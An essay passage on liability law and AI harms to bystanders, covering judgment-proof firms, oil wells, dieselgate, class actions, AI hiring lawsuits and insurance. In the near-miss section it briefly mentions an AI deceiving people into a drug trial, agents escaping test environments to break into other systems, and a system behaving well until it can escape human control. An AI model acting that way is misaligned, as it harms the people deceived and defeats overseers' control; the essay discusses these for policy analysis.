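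Che and Spier find that, for a given amount of borrowing, secured loans give the owner more reason to take care than other kinds of finance do. A lender who is sure of repayment charges less interest, which leaves the owner with more to lose in an accident. But owners borrow too much. Che and Spier would therefore let secured lenders be repaid before victims up to a limit, and make any lending above it wait until the victims have been paid.

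They use New York's taxi trade as an example. In a famous case from that trade, *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a cab sued both the company that owned it and William Carlton, who allegedly controlled that company and nine others. Each company had just two cabs, with the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab, and a dissenting judge noted that the cabs seemed to be mortgaged. New York's highest court held that splitting up a business like this was not enough to make its owner pay personally.

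Firms can also sell a liability before it falls due. Oil companies have to plug their wells when production ends, because unplugged wells can leak. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find that American wells change owners often, and that low-revenue wells tend to go to low-revenue firms. Under their new owners, these wells produce about as much as comparable wells, but are less likely to be plugged. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026) notes that the data come from California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania, and that some of these sales may also save costs.

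### Evidence from oil wells, factories and tankers

Texas provides the best test of making small firms answerable for more of the harm they do. A 2001 law required oil and gas producers to arrange financial cover for clean-up costs they might not be able to pay. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) compared producers before and after the requirement took effect. Each firm had to comply at its next annual licence renewal, in a month assigned by the state, so firms could not choose their own deadlines.

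Among the smallest fifth of producers, 28.3% left the industry in the year the requirement took effect, up from 16.5% the year before, according to Boomhower's online appendix. The rate for the largest fifth stayed at about 7%. The number of unplugged wells that departing firms abandoned for the state to deal with fell from about 16 a month to about three. The rate at which firms broke the rules fell by about 23%.

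*Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) reports that small drillers' violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably while large drillers' hardly changed. This difference would be expected from the asset thresholds, since large firms could already pay for the harm they caused. It also makes a general improvement in drilling technology a less likely explanation. Much of the benefit came from a change in who was drilling, as small firms cut production, those with the worst environmental records tended to leave, and larger firms with better records took over most of the output.

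The beneficiaries included many bystanders, since more than 15 million Americans live within a mile of an oil or gas well, according to UCSD's *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*. But the law did not end the problem. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reports that Texas now has a record backlog of more than 11,000 abandoned wells, and owners can put off paying to plug a well by producing a token amount from it.

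#### When parent companies no longer had to pay

A 1998 US Supreme Court ruling created something close to the reverse experiment. Under the federal Superfund law, polluters must pay to clean up toxic sites. Regional appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for a subsidiary that couldn't. Some held the parent responsible if it controlled the subsidiary or was able to, while others did so only in cases such as fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. Parent companies gained protection in regions that had used those tests, while little changed for those in regions that had already required something like fraud.

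Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to study the factories of 6,953 parent companies between 1994 and 2003. They compared factories that had the same parent or used the same chemicals but were in different regions. Where parents gained protection, factories released 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground over the next five years. They also became 15–17% less likely to change their production processes to prevent pollution. Akey and Appel found no sign that the factories were producing more, so they seem to have released more waste because they took less care.

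The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts, which supports Shavell's explanation. It was fairly small, possibly because other rules on toxic waste still applied. The factories reported their own emissions, although an audit by the regulator found the reports fairly accurate. A later study of chemical companies found that one extra layer of subsidiaries was associated with 39% higher toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. That link is harder to interpret, because companies that already pollute heavily have more reason to add layers.

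#### Why oil companies took shipping back

After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress raised the liability of tanker owners and operators, and most coastal states set no upper limit. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found that the major oil companies then did more of the shipping, although people in the industry had predicted that they would leave it to small operators with old ships and few assets. The major companies' share of the crude oil shipped between American ports rose from 28.8% in 1989 to 62.2% in 1990 and about 67% from 1992 onwards. In Britain, where the law didn't change, the amount they carried rose by only 12% in 1990 and fell back the next year.

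Brooks' explanation is that hiring a poor carrier is risky if the oil company may have to pay what the carrier can't. In Brooks' model, a spill does 1,000 of damage and the carrier owns 500. With so little to lose, the carrier skimps on safety and doubles the chance of a spill. Hiring it is still profitable if the oil company's chance of having to cover the shortfall is below 70%. If the damage doubles to 2,000, the threshold drops to about 57%. Heavier liability can therefore lead a company to do dangerous work itself, if a court might trace harm caused by a contractor back to the company.

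American companies usually aren't liable for the carelessness of independent contractors. There are exceptions, for example if the company controlled the work or chose an incompetent contractor, and some states made cargo owners liable for clean-up costs. The companies also had reputations to protect. But many moved their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with names unlike the parent's, so they weren't simply accepting responsibility.

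The jump in 1990 is surprisingly large, given that the law passed only in August of that year. The major companies' share of American tanker capacity stayed at about 31% until 1991, so most of the early change must have come from how they used ships rather than from buying them. By contrast, Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in an earlier study, which Brooks cites, that attempts to escape liability had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20%.

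The type of harm may explain the difference. Ringleb and Wiggins studied hazards that take years to appear, by which time a small contractor may have closed and its victims may not know who hired it. An oil spill is visible at once, and the oil's owner is soon known. A robotaxi crash is similarly easy to see and trace. Harm from hiring software is more like the slow hazards, so an employer would risk less by leaving the screening to a small vendor.

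### Which AI firms would fall short

A small deployer is in much the same position as the tanker operator. A start-up might rent a model from a large developer, set agents to work on thousands of sales calls, and own little beyond some laptops. It would then have little to lose if its agents defrauded or defamed outsiders. The example of Brooks' tanker companies suggests that the developer would choose its customers more carefully if courts could make it pay the damages those customers can't. If courts never held anyone but the deployer liable, a large company could put its riskiest uses of AI into a subsidiary with few assets, a tactic that *Bestfoods* made safer for polluters.

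This solution is less useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their makers can't supervise users or cut them off, and often charge nothing, so they have no price to add expected damages to. Weil thinks courts could plausibly hold the maker liable even when someone else modified the model before doing harm with it. But the maker may be a university group with a small budget, or a foreign company with no assets where the victim lives. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, but these wouldn't help when the maker doesn't have enough money to pay.

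Weil also warns that openly releasing an advanced model may help other developers catch up, which may push the leading companies to release new products too hastily. If one of those products hurts somebody, the victim can't sue the company that released the original model.

A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers and is never identified pays no damages, regardless of the criminal's assets or how high the damages are set. The hospital can sue only someone it can find, such as the company that hosted the model, and it may not know which model the attacker used. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private computer, the attacker may have the only record of its use.

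The largest developers can pay for most of the injuries described so far, including a verdict the size of the one against Tesla. They become judgment-proof only in a catastrophe. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) compares the possible damage to that of Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $125 billion, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. A developer with assets of $1 trillion could pay for a disaster the size of the hurricane, but for only about 6% of one the size of the pandemic. That corresponds to assets of 6 in the care example, far below the threshold under either rule.

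Even that figure overstates what an AI company could pay. Much of its value lies in the profits investors expect it to make, and those expectations would probably collapse after a catastrophe, just when the victims needed the money. Friedman adds that the race to release the most capable model gives developers another reason to neglect safety, since a company that slows down may lose customers and investors to a rival.

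### Making somebody else pay

Lawmakers could keep poor firms out of dangerous work by requiring a minimum level of assets, but Shavell argues that this would exclude too many of them. A chemical plant might be able to cause several million dollars of damage, but so rarely that the expected harm is only $100,000. An operator willing to pay $100,000 for that risk should be allowed to run the plant, but may not have the $2 million in assets that the law requires. Compulsory insurance would exclude fewer firms because the operator would need only enough money for the premium.

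Safety rules work on firms without assets if regulators know what to require, though a firm that follows the rules still pays nothing for any harm it causes. The threat of prison can influence managers even when their companies have no assets left, but Shavell notes that it is expensive to carry out. The remaining option is to hold a richer party liable if it can control the risk, such as a parent company or the developer whose AI a small deployer uses, but the largest AI developers have no such party above them.

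#### Shared liability among rivals

Friedman proposes that if a frontier developer, meaning one that builds the most advanced models, causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the harm, all the other frontier developers should have to pay the rest. Each one's share would depend on how risky it was, under a formula that might include its computing power, model size and AI revenue. American states already have a similar arrangement for insurance companies. When one fails, its competitors help to pay its policyholders.

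Suppose five developers have assets of 100 each, and one of them causes a disaster costing 400. Today the victims would get 100. Under Friedman's scheme, the other four developers would pay 75 each, and the victims would get the full 400.

The developer that causes the disaster still loses only its 100, so the scheme doesn't directly make it more careful. Any extra pressure has to come from its competitors. Suppose it has a 2% chance each year of causing the disaster, and an outside audit costing 1 would halve that chance. The audit would save each of its four competitors an expected 0.75, which isn't enough for any of them to pay for it alone. Together they would save 3, so they should be willing to share the cost.

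They would also have to persuade the careless developer to let the auditors in. Friedman suggests that developers could sign safety agreements with one another, or set up a joint insurance fund like those of some large American law firms, with better terms for members that meet higher standards. The developers would also have a reason to share safety tools that are hard to sell at a profit. Because close cooperation between competitors can break competition law, Friedman would consider an explicit exemption. However, companies that may legally agree to delay a release for safety could also use the agreement to keep prices up.

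Friedman would make other developers pay only once the developer responsible for the harm has nothing left. That developer would have at least as much reason to be careful as it does now, when the public bears any harm it cannot pay for. This convincingly answers the objection that developers will take more risks if their competitors have to pay for the harm they cause. But Friedman weakens the answer by suggesting that it might sometimes be better to keep the developer in business, for example if it were close to a breakthrough in safety. A developer that expected to be rescued would have less to fear, although Friedman would make it repay the money over time.

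The formula is a bigger problem because computing power, model size and revenue reflect a developer's size but are poor measures of its care. A large, cautious company could owe more for a competitor's disaster than a smaller, reckless one. All the developers together might still be unable to pay for another pandemic. Open-weight makers with few assets would contribute little, and foreign ones might refuse to pay. Friedman also accepts that the scheme has no force if victims can rarely show that the first developer was liable.

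#### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would make a developer pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system does limited harm that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for that risk. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The company would compensate those people and also pay punitive damages for having used a system that deceives humans to get what it wants, because a more capable system with the same flaw might do much more damage.

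Charging developers for near misses works only if near misses are common enough. If there are N near misses for every catastrophe, the charge for each near miss should be the harm from the catastrophe divided by N. Suppose a developer and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion for each one. With 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, the charges can cover a catastrophe costing up to $10 trillion. With only ten, the limit is $100 billion, which is less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Weil says when near misses are this rare, even punitive damages are unlikely to make developers guard against the most extreme risks.

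Nobody knows what N is for AI. The agents that escaped from test environments in 2026 and broke into other organisations' systems could count as near misses, and they suggest that warnings do occur. But Weil points out that a system that understood its situation better might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. The most dangerous flaws might then produce the fewest warnings. Large charges would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses that outsiders had not noticed.

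Courts would also have to estimate how likely the larger disaster was and how much harm it would have done. Weil favours lawsuits partly because they start from a real injury, but the main part of this award would depend on an event that did not happen. Weil recognises this difficulty and wants safety researchers to develop better ways to estimate these risks.

American courts may not allow awards on the necessary scale. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, a jury awarded fishermen $287 million in compensation and $5 billion in punitive damages, about 17 times as much, and an appeals court threw out the punitive award as excessive. Under Weil's proposal, a near miss that did $1 million of harm might require $1 billion in punitive damages. Tesla's supporters say Florida limits punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce that award to $3 million, so the proposal would probably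 need new legislation.

Friedman's scheme would do more for the victims of a catastrophe, because Weil's punitive damages would go to people hurt in near misses and leave no fund for anyone hurt later. Weil's proposal puts more direct pressure on the developer whose system is dangerous, and could do so in time to fix it. Legislators could adopt both, but neither would have much effect on a small deployer that can't pay even ordinary damages. If near misses turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring a regulator's approval before a developer could release an advanced system, as the United States does for medicines.

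## Harms spread thinly over many people

Even a firm that can afford to pay damages may pay nothing if it does a little harm to each of many people. Suppose an AI agent wrongly costs a million strangers $50 each, or $50 million in total. If a lawsuit costs $5,000, even a victim who is certain to win would lose $4,950 by suing, so nobody sues and the firm pays nothing. A single lawsuit on behalf of all the victims might cost $10 million, or $10 each, and leave each of them with $40.

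The only obstacle in this example is the small size of each loss. People often confuse it with two other problems, which need different remedies:

- **The loss is too small.** Combining the claims solves this problem, as in the example.
- **The cause is untraceable.** A family may lose its savings to a fraudster and never learn which company's AI model wrote the messages, if any did. The loss is large enough to sue over, but the family can't prove who should pay. Combining claims helps only if a court accepts proof about a group in place of proof about each member.
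- **The law doesn't compensate the loss.** If software rejects a good job applicant because it misread her CV, she usually has no claim in American law, even if she can prove exactly what happened. A million applicants like her have no claim either.

### The deaths from Volkswagen's diesel cars

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and changed how the pollution controls worked during them. On the road, the cars sold in the United States emitted 10 to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which help form fine particles and ozone.

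Barrett, Speth and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health*, estimated how many Americans this pollution would kill. They worked in four steps:

1. Road tests of two of the cars implied average emissions of 0.93 grams per kilometre, compared with 0.019 in the official laboratory test.
2. Sales figures and a model of car use suggested that the 482,000 affected cars would drive about 40.5 billion kilometres by the end of 2015. They would therefore release nearly 37 million extra kilograms of nitrogen oxides.
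3. An atmospheric model estimated how much this increased people's exposure to fine particles and ozone.
4. Medical research on exposure and death rates turned the extra exposure into a number of deaths.

Barrett and colleagues estimated that the pollution released by the Volkswagen cars between 2008 and 2015 would cause 59 early deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 150, at a cost of about $450 million. If nobody repaired the cars, they expected about 140 more deaths and a total cost of $1.4 billion, or $2,800 per car. A separate study, *Public health impact and economic costs of Volkswagen's lack of compliance* (2016), used a US Environmental Protection Agency model and estimated 5 to 50 deaths for each year the cars were in use.

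The $450 million in harm averages about $1.40 for each of about 320 million Americans. But the people who died lost far more, and their families would have had good reason to sue if they had known the cause.

Families who lost someone to fine particles had no way of knowing whether Volkswagen was responsible. The agency attributed about 160,000 early deaths to fine particles in 2010, while Barrett and colleagues attributed 51 deaths over eight years to Volkswagen's particles. If 2010 was a typical year, the chance that Volkswagen caused any particular death from fine particles was about one in 25,000. A civil court requires a chance of more than one in two, so every family that sued would lose, even though Volkswagen almost certainly caused at least one death.

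*The Impact of Car Pollution on Infant and Child Health* (Alexander and Schwandt, 2022) compared places that received different numbers of the cars. The working-paper version reports that a 10% increase in car exhaust raised the rate of low birth weight by 1.9% and the rate of acute asthma attacks among children by 8%. This is strong evidence that the cars harmed children, but again it can't show whether they harmed a particular child.

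Europe had many more of the Volkswagen diesel cars. Chossière, Malina and colleagues estimated in *Public health impacts of excess NOx emissions from Volkswagen diesel passenger vehicles* (2017) that excess emissions from the cars driven in Germany had caused 1,200 early deaths by the end of 2015. About 60% of the cost of these deaths fell on people outside Germany, who had no vote there.

Other carmakers' diesels also polluted far more on the road than in tests. CREA's *Health impacts of diesel vehicles suspected of using prohibited defeat devices* covers all makers' diesels with suspiciously high emissions and attributes 124,000 early deaths in the EU and UK to them since 2009, or nearly 8,000 a year. ClientEarth, an environmental law group that campaigns on the issue, commissioned the study (ClientEarth, *124,000 premature deaths in EU and UK*, 2025). But the Norwegian Meteorological Institute's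 *5,000 deaths anually from dieselgate in Europe* gives an annual figure of the same order.

### Who received Volkswagen's money

In 2016 Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle with American regulators and car owners over the cars that Barrett and colleagues studied.

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| People who had bought or leased the cars | Up to $10 billion |
| State projects to reduce nitrogen oxide pollution | $2.7 billion |
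| Charging stations and promotion of electric cars | $2 billion |
| People who breathed the fumes | No direct payment |

The owners' share came to as much as $21,000 per car, about seven times the estimated health cost. Most of it was the price of buying the cars back.

The people who breathed the fumes still benefited. The state projects replaced old diesel buses and lorries, among other things, and the settlement required Volkswagen to repair or remove at least 85% of the cars. Barrett and colleagues had estimated that repairing all the cars by the end of 2016 would prevent about 130 deaths. Without payment, owners had little reason to bring in a car that drove well, so paying them also protected other people.

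Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, which brought its American bill to about $19 billion, nearly 14 times the health cost of leaving the cars unrepaired. A company considering the same fraud should expect to pay more than that health cost, on average, if the authorities have at least a 7% chance of catching it. The deterrent is just as strong even though the money doesn't go to the victims. The bill somewhat overstates the penalty, though, because Volkswagen got many of the cars back.

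More than half of the bill, however, depended on Volkswagen having deceived its customers. If the law had allowed such dirty cars and the company had sold them openly, the buyers would have had no complaint, but just as many people would have died. Liability worked well here because the same lie harmed both customers and bystanders. An employer whose hiring software turns away good applicants may have received the product it was promised, and so have no complaint.

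English lawsuits against other carmakers follow the same pattern. The law firm Leigh Day represents more than 260,000 drivers, according to its *Diesel drivers urged to hold manufacturers to account following damning emissions report*. ClientEarth and the clean-air group Mums for Lungs had to seek the court's permission to intervene, which would let them make arguments but not receive damages. Mishcon de Reya's *Campaign groups seek to intervene in Dieselgate litigation* (2025) reports that the High Court let them proceed with their applications.

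### Ways to combine claims

#### Class actions

In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. American courts allow class actions for damages only if the questions the victims share outweigh those that differ from person to person. Class actions therefore suit a million people who each lost $50 to the same software error much better than they suit victims of AI-assisted fraud, who each believed a different message for different reasons.

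Every member of a class action must have suffered a real harm. The credit bureau TransUnion used software that wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. In 2021 the US Supreme Court limited damages for the false flags to the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to other businesses.

Many companies' terms of service forbid class actions and send disputes to private arbitration, but those terms don't usually bind bystanders.

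#### Market-share liability

Doctors once gave pregnant women a drug called DES to prevent miscarriages, and some of their daughters later developed cancer. Judith Sindell, one of the daughters, couldn't find out which of about 200 manufacturers had made the pills her mother took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California let her sue companies that together had supplied a substantial share of the market. Each had to pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it hadn't made those pills. A company with 20% of the market pays 20% of each daughter's damages, so its total payments roughly equal the harm its pills caused.

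Many American courts have rejected this rule or limited it to DES. It works best when the products are identical, and AI models aren't. Suppose two developers each have half the market, and one model refuses nine in ten requests to write a fraudulent message while the other refuses one in ten. If fraudsters send each model the same number of requests, the second model writes 90% of the fraudulent messages, but the two developers would split the damages equally. A court could adjust the shares by testing the models, but it would have to know how they behaved at the time of the fraud and allow for models that criminals run privately.

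*Sindell* also wouldn't have helped the families of people killed by diesel fumes. The plaintiff in that case didn't know who had made the product that harmed her. Here the manufacturer, Volkswagen, is known, but nobody can tell which deaths its cars caused. A court could in theory order Volkswagen to pay every family one 25,000th of the value of a life, which would be about $320 using Barrett and colleagues' average value of $8.1 million. Families would then not have to prove that Volkswagen's cars caused a particular death, but each claim would be too small to bring alone.

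#### Fixed damages

Some laws set a sum, called statutory damages, that victims can claim for each violation without proving what they lost. An American who receives an illegal automated call can claim $500, for example, and in 2024 the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that the rule covers calls with AI-generated voices.

If each of the million victims who lost $50 could claim $500, a class action would be worth $500 million, and lawyers would compete to bring it. But the firm would then pay ten times the harm it caused. In Illinois, the restaurant chain White Castle faced a possible bill of $17 billion because the state's law on fingerprints and facial scans set damages of at least $1,000 for every scan. The state changed the law in 2024 to count people instead of scans.

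#### Suits by public authorities

A government can penalise a company for breaking a rule without identifying any victims. Barrett and colleagues calculated that American law allowed fines of up to $41,250 per Volkswagen, about 15 times the health cost. That figure combined two penalties, one of which was only $3,750, so the maximum fine depended heavily on which violation the government could prove.

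A public authority also has to notice the violation. Volkswagen sold the cars for years before researchers at West Virginia University measured their emissions on the road. If no rule forbids the harmful conduct, the authority may have nothing to enforce.

### People judged by software that others bought

Discrimination law can help some bystanders even when they can't trace what caused their harm. Under a rule called disparate impact, a practice can be illegal if it harms a protected group more than others, even if nobody meant it to.

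Suppose hiring software rejects 50% of younger applicants and 60% of equally qualified older ones. Of 1,000 older applicants, it rejects 600, which is 100 more than it would at the younger applicants' rate. Nobody can tell which 100 people those are, and each of the 600 has only a one-in-six chance of being one of them. Statistics can show that the software disadvantages older people as a group, but it is harder to decide who should receive money and how much.

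#### SafeRent

SafeRent sells landlords a score for each rental applicant. Mary Louis and Monica Douglas sued it in Massachusetts in 2022 on behalf of tenants with housing vouchers, which on average cover more than 73% of the rent. Cohen Milstein's *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a summary by one of the law firms that represented them, says the score did not account for the vouchers. The score also relied partly on credit history, which allegedly lowered the scores of Black and Hispanic applicants.

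SafeRent argued that landlords made the final decision, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. The judge let the housing discrimination claims proceed in 2023 because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that landlords relied on SafeRent's score alone. Landlords also couldn't adjust the score, which made it hard for SafeRent to blame them.

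SafeRent settled for $2.275 million. The *Final Approval Order* (2024) from the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts limits the payments to Massachusetts voucher holders who were denied housing because of their SafeRent score, and says the settlement is not an admission of liability. Massachusetts forbids discrimination based on the source of a tenant's income. In a state without such a law, a voucher holder who couldn't show racial discrimination might have had no claim.

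The changes to SafeRent's product probably matter more than the money. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reports that landlords who want a score must certify that the applicant doesn't have a voucher. Greater Boston Legal Services' *Rental Applicants Using Housing Vouchers Settle Ground-Breaking Discrimination Class Action Against SafeRent* (2024) adds that if SafeRent wants to use a new score after five years, an independent organisation that the plaintiffs accept must validate it first. The lawsuit produced a certification requirement that protects applicants, who are not SafeRent's customers, and gave their representatives a say in who does the certifying.

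#### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. He is suing Workday, not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability. Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Workday had suggested that this group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to avoid telling the people affected about the case.

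More than 15,000 people have since joined. In June 2026 Lin also refused to dismiss claims under California law, partly because Workday is based in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group and to reject wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out Workday's arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the great majority of the 15,000. It also says that the data disclosed in the case doesn't include applicants' ages, and that employers choose which features to switch on and whom to reject. Workday says the plaintiffs describe the same silence and rejections from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that didn't.

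The court hasn't ruled on any of this, and the hearing is on 9 March 2027. But the missing ages would be a serious problem, because without them it is hard to compare older applicants with younger ones. Workday can also blame its customers more plausibly than SafeRent could, since employers configure its software and can ignore the results. If Lin breaks up the group, each applicant will have to sue alone over jobs they might not have got anyway, and few will think it worthwhile.

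### Sexual images of real people

AI tools can turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic sexual image. The person in the photograph often has no dealings with the company that made the tool, and that one person's loss can be severe enough to justify a lawsuit. The obstacle to suing is more often the difficulty of finding out who made the image and with which tool.

Suing is easier when the tool publishes the image itself. Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in January 2026, alleging that its chatbot Grok had made sexual images of her at the request of users of X, the social network where Grok posts its replies. Other people have filed proposed class actions against the company. These victims don't need market-share liability because the images came from a known system. Their losses differ, but their cases share the question of whether xAI released the feature without reasonable safeguards. Section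 230, an American law, protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it may not protect a company whose own software created the image.

xAI sued St. Clair in return, arguing that X's terms of service required her to bring her case in Texas. She had an account on X, so the company could treat her as a customer even though she hadn't asked for the images.

Public authorities can act for victims who can't identify anyone to sue. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that "undress" people in photographs, and by the following year several of the sites had closed or blocked Californians. A federal law passed in 2025 requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but leaves enforcement of that requirement to a regulator.

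Fixed damages could add to the pressure. In January 2026 the US Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims claim $150,000 without proving their losses. At that rate, 10,000 victims would have claims worth $1.5 billion. But the bill targets people who knowingly make or share the images, so an AI company could argue that only its users are liable.

### Why Anthropic paid authors $1.5 billion

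On 20 July 2026 a federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Anthropic had downloaded pirated books and used them to train its chatbot, Claude. It will pay about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed payment for 91% of them, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued as the owners of copied books, not as customers of Claude. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that the judge rejected objections that the sum was too small.

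*Bartz* is a copyright case, not an injury case. Copyright law treats unauthorised copying as a wrong in itself, so the authors didn't have to prove that Anthropic had been careless, that Claude had behaved badly or that they had lost any sales.

American copyright law also sets damages of $750 to $30,000 per work in most cases, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. For 482,000 books, the usual minimum is about $360 million and the maximum is over $72 billion. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to settle, even for four times the minimum.

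The victims were also unusually easy to find, and Anthropic had enough money to pay them. Anthropic's files showed which books it had downloaded, and the official copyright register helped show who owned them. The settlement covers only books whose owners had registered them in time. These are a small part of the millions Anthropic took, although many of those were duplicates. Even so, the claim rate is far above the one in ten among Americans injured in accidents.

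The settlement gives AI companies a reason to buy books instead of pirating them, but no reason to make their systems safer for people who are not their customers. The first judge in the case, William Alsup, had ruled in 2025 that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was legal. On that view, a company can buy one copy of a novel, train on it and owe nothing more, even if readers then turn to the chatbot for similar stories. An author could receive $3,000 for a pirated copy but no compensation if competition from the chatbot ruined their career.

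Most other AI harms to bystanders lack at least one of the features that made *Bartz* so valuable. Nobody has a list of the people defrauded with a particular model's help. A hiring company may have a list of everyone its software scored, but a rejected applicant has no fixed sum to claim. Legislators could set one, such as $500 for each person a company scores without telling them. A million such applicants would together have claims worth $500 million, but a company could avoid this liability by disclosing the scoring, without changing the software.

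Facial recognition comes closest to *Bartz*. Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from the internet so that police forces could identify the people in them. Those people sued, partly under the Illinois law that sets fixed damages. Clearview couldn't afford a large payment, so the settlement a federal judge approved in March 2025 instead gave the victims a claim to 23% of the company's value, then worth about $52 million. They will receive more if Clearview does well.

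## What happens when insurers carry the risk

A start-up that can't pay a bystander's damages from its own assets may have an insurer that can. Liability insurance pays what a policyholder owes to the people who sue it, up to a limit. Shavell, in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, calculates from 1990 figures that insurers made over 90% of tort payments in the United States.

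Insurance can also make the injury more likely. The prospect of paying damages is supposed to make a firm careful, but an insured firm has less reason to take care because its insurer pays. Economists call this moral hazard. Shavell notes that people in the early nineteenth century would have considered liability insurance immoral, and that the Soviet Union banned it. American law still sometimes forbids cover for punitive damages. Where it does, a developer could not insure against the charges that Weil proposes for near misses. That would keep the deterrent strong but limit the charges to what the developer itself can pay.

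### What a premium does to a firm's choices

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, asks whether the law should require people who might harm others to buy liability insurance. The answer depends largely on whether insurers can observe how careful their policyholders are and set premiums accordingly. If they can, compulsory cover makes people with few assets more careful, but otherwise it makes them less careful.

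The care example shows both results. Suppose the law requires a firm to insure against the full 100 of harm, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out.

| Care | Cost of care | Premium tied to care | Total cost | Flat premium | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| High | 6 | 8 | 14 | 15 | 21 |

If the premium depends on how much care the firm takes, the firm chooses moderate care, as it would if it had to pay for all the harm itself. If the premium is flat, care costs the firm money and saves it nothing, so it takes none. The insurer expects this and charges 15.

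Under strict liability, an uninsured firm with assets of 30 takes no care. Insurance with a premium tied to care cuts its chance of an accident from 15% to 10%, and victims receive their full loss of 100 instead of 30. Insurance with a flat premium also pays victims in full, but the chance of an accident stays at 15%. A flat premium is more dangerous when the firm has assets of 70, because without insurance such a firm has enough to lose that it takes moderate care. With a flat premium it stops taking care, and its chance of an accident rises from 10% to 15%. Victims then receive 100 instead of 70, which may be enough for someone whose property is damaged but doesn't help someone who is killed.

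Paying the premium can itself weaken an injurer's incentive to take care. In one of Shavell's examples, an injurer with assets of 50 can spend 2.49 on care to cut the chance of doing 100 of harm from 15% to 10%. An accident would take all 50, so care saves an expected 2.50 (5% of 50), slightly more than it costs. If the injurer must first pay even 1 for partial cover, only 49 remains to lose, so care saves 2.45 and is no longer worth its cost. Requiring a minimum level of assets can work better than requiring insurance in such a case, though it keeps some worthwhile businesses out.

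Insurers who can't observe care often leave part of each loss with the policyholder. In the care example, the firm would have to bear more than 60 of the loss before it was worth spending 3 on moderate care. A firm with assets of 30 can't pay that much, so this remedy fails for the firms that most need insurance.

A flat premium can still discourage a firm from doing too much of something dangerous. Suppose the injurer in the earlier activity example pays 15 per round. The third round brings a benefit of only 9, so the injurer stops after two. Expected harm is 30, half of what it would be without liability, even though the injurer takes no care. An insurer that charges by the number of AI agents a firm runs could have a similar effect without knowing how safe they are.

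Shavell thinks compulsory insurance tends to be undesirable when a firm's victims are its own customers, because customers consider the danger when deciding what to buy. The argument for requiring insurance applies mainly when the victims are not customers.

### How insurers learn who is careful

To avoid charging every firm the same premium, insurers can inspect firms, require particular precautions, exclude some kinds of harm, refuse to pay when a policyholder breaks the terms, or refuse to insure a firm at all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives examples from several industries. Cyber insurers often require customers to use two-factor authentication. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers power plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts each premium based on the results.

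Insurers also sometimes pay for research that no single policyholder would fund. Property insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment for fire risks, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers, academics and staff of AI companies. Car insurers later paid for crash tests and lobbied for compulsory airbags.

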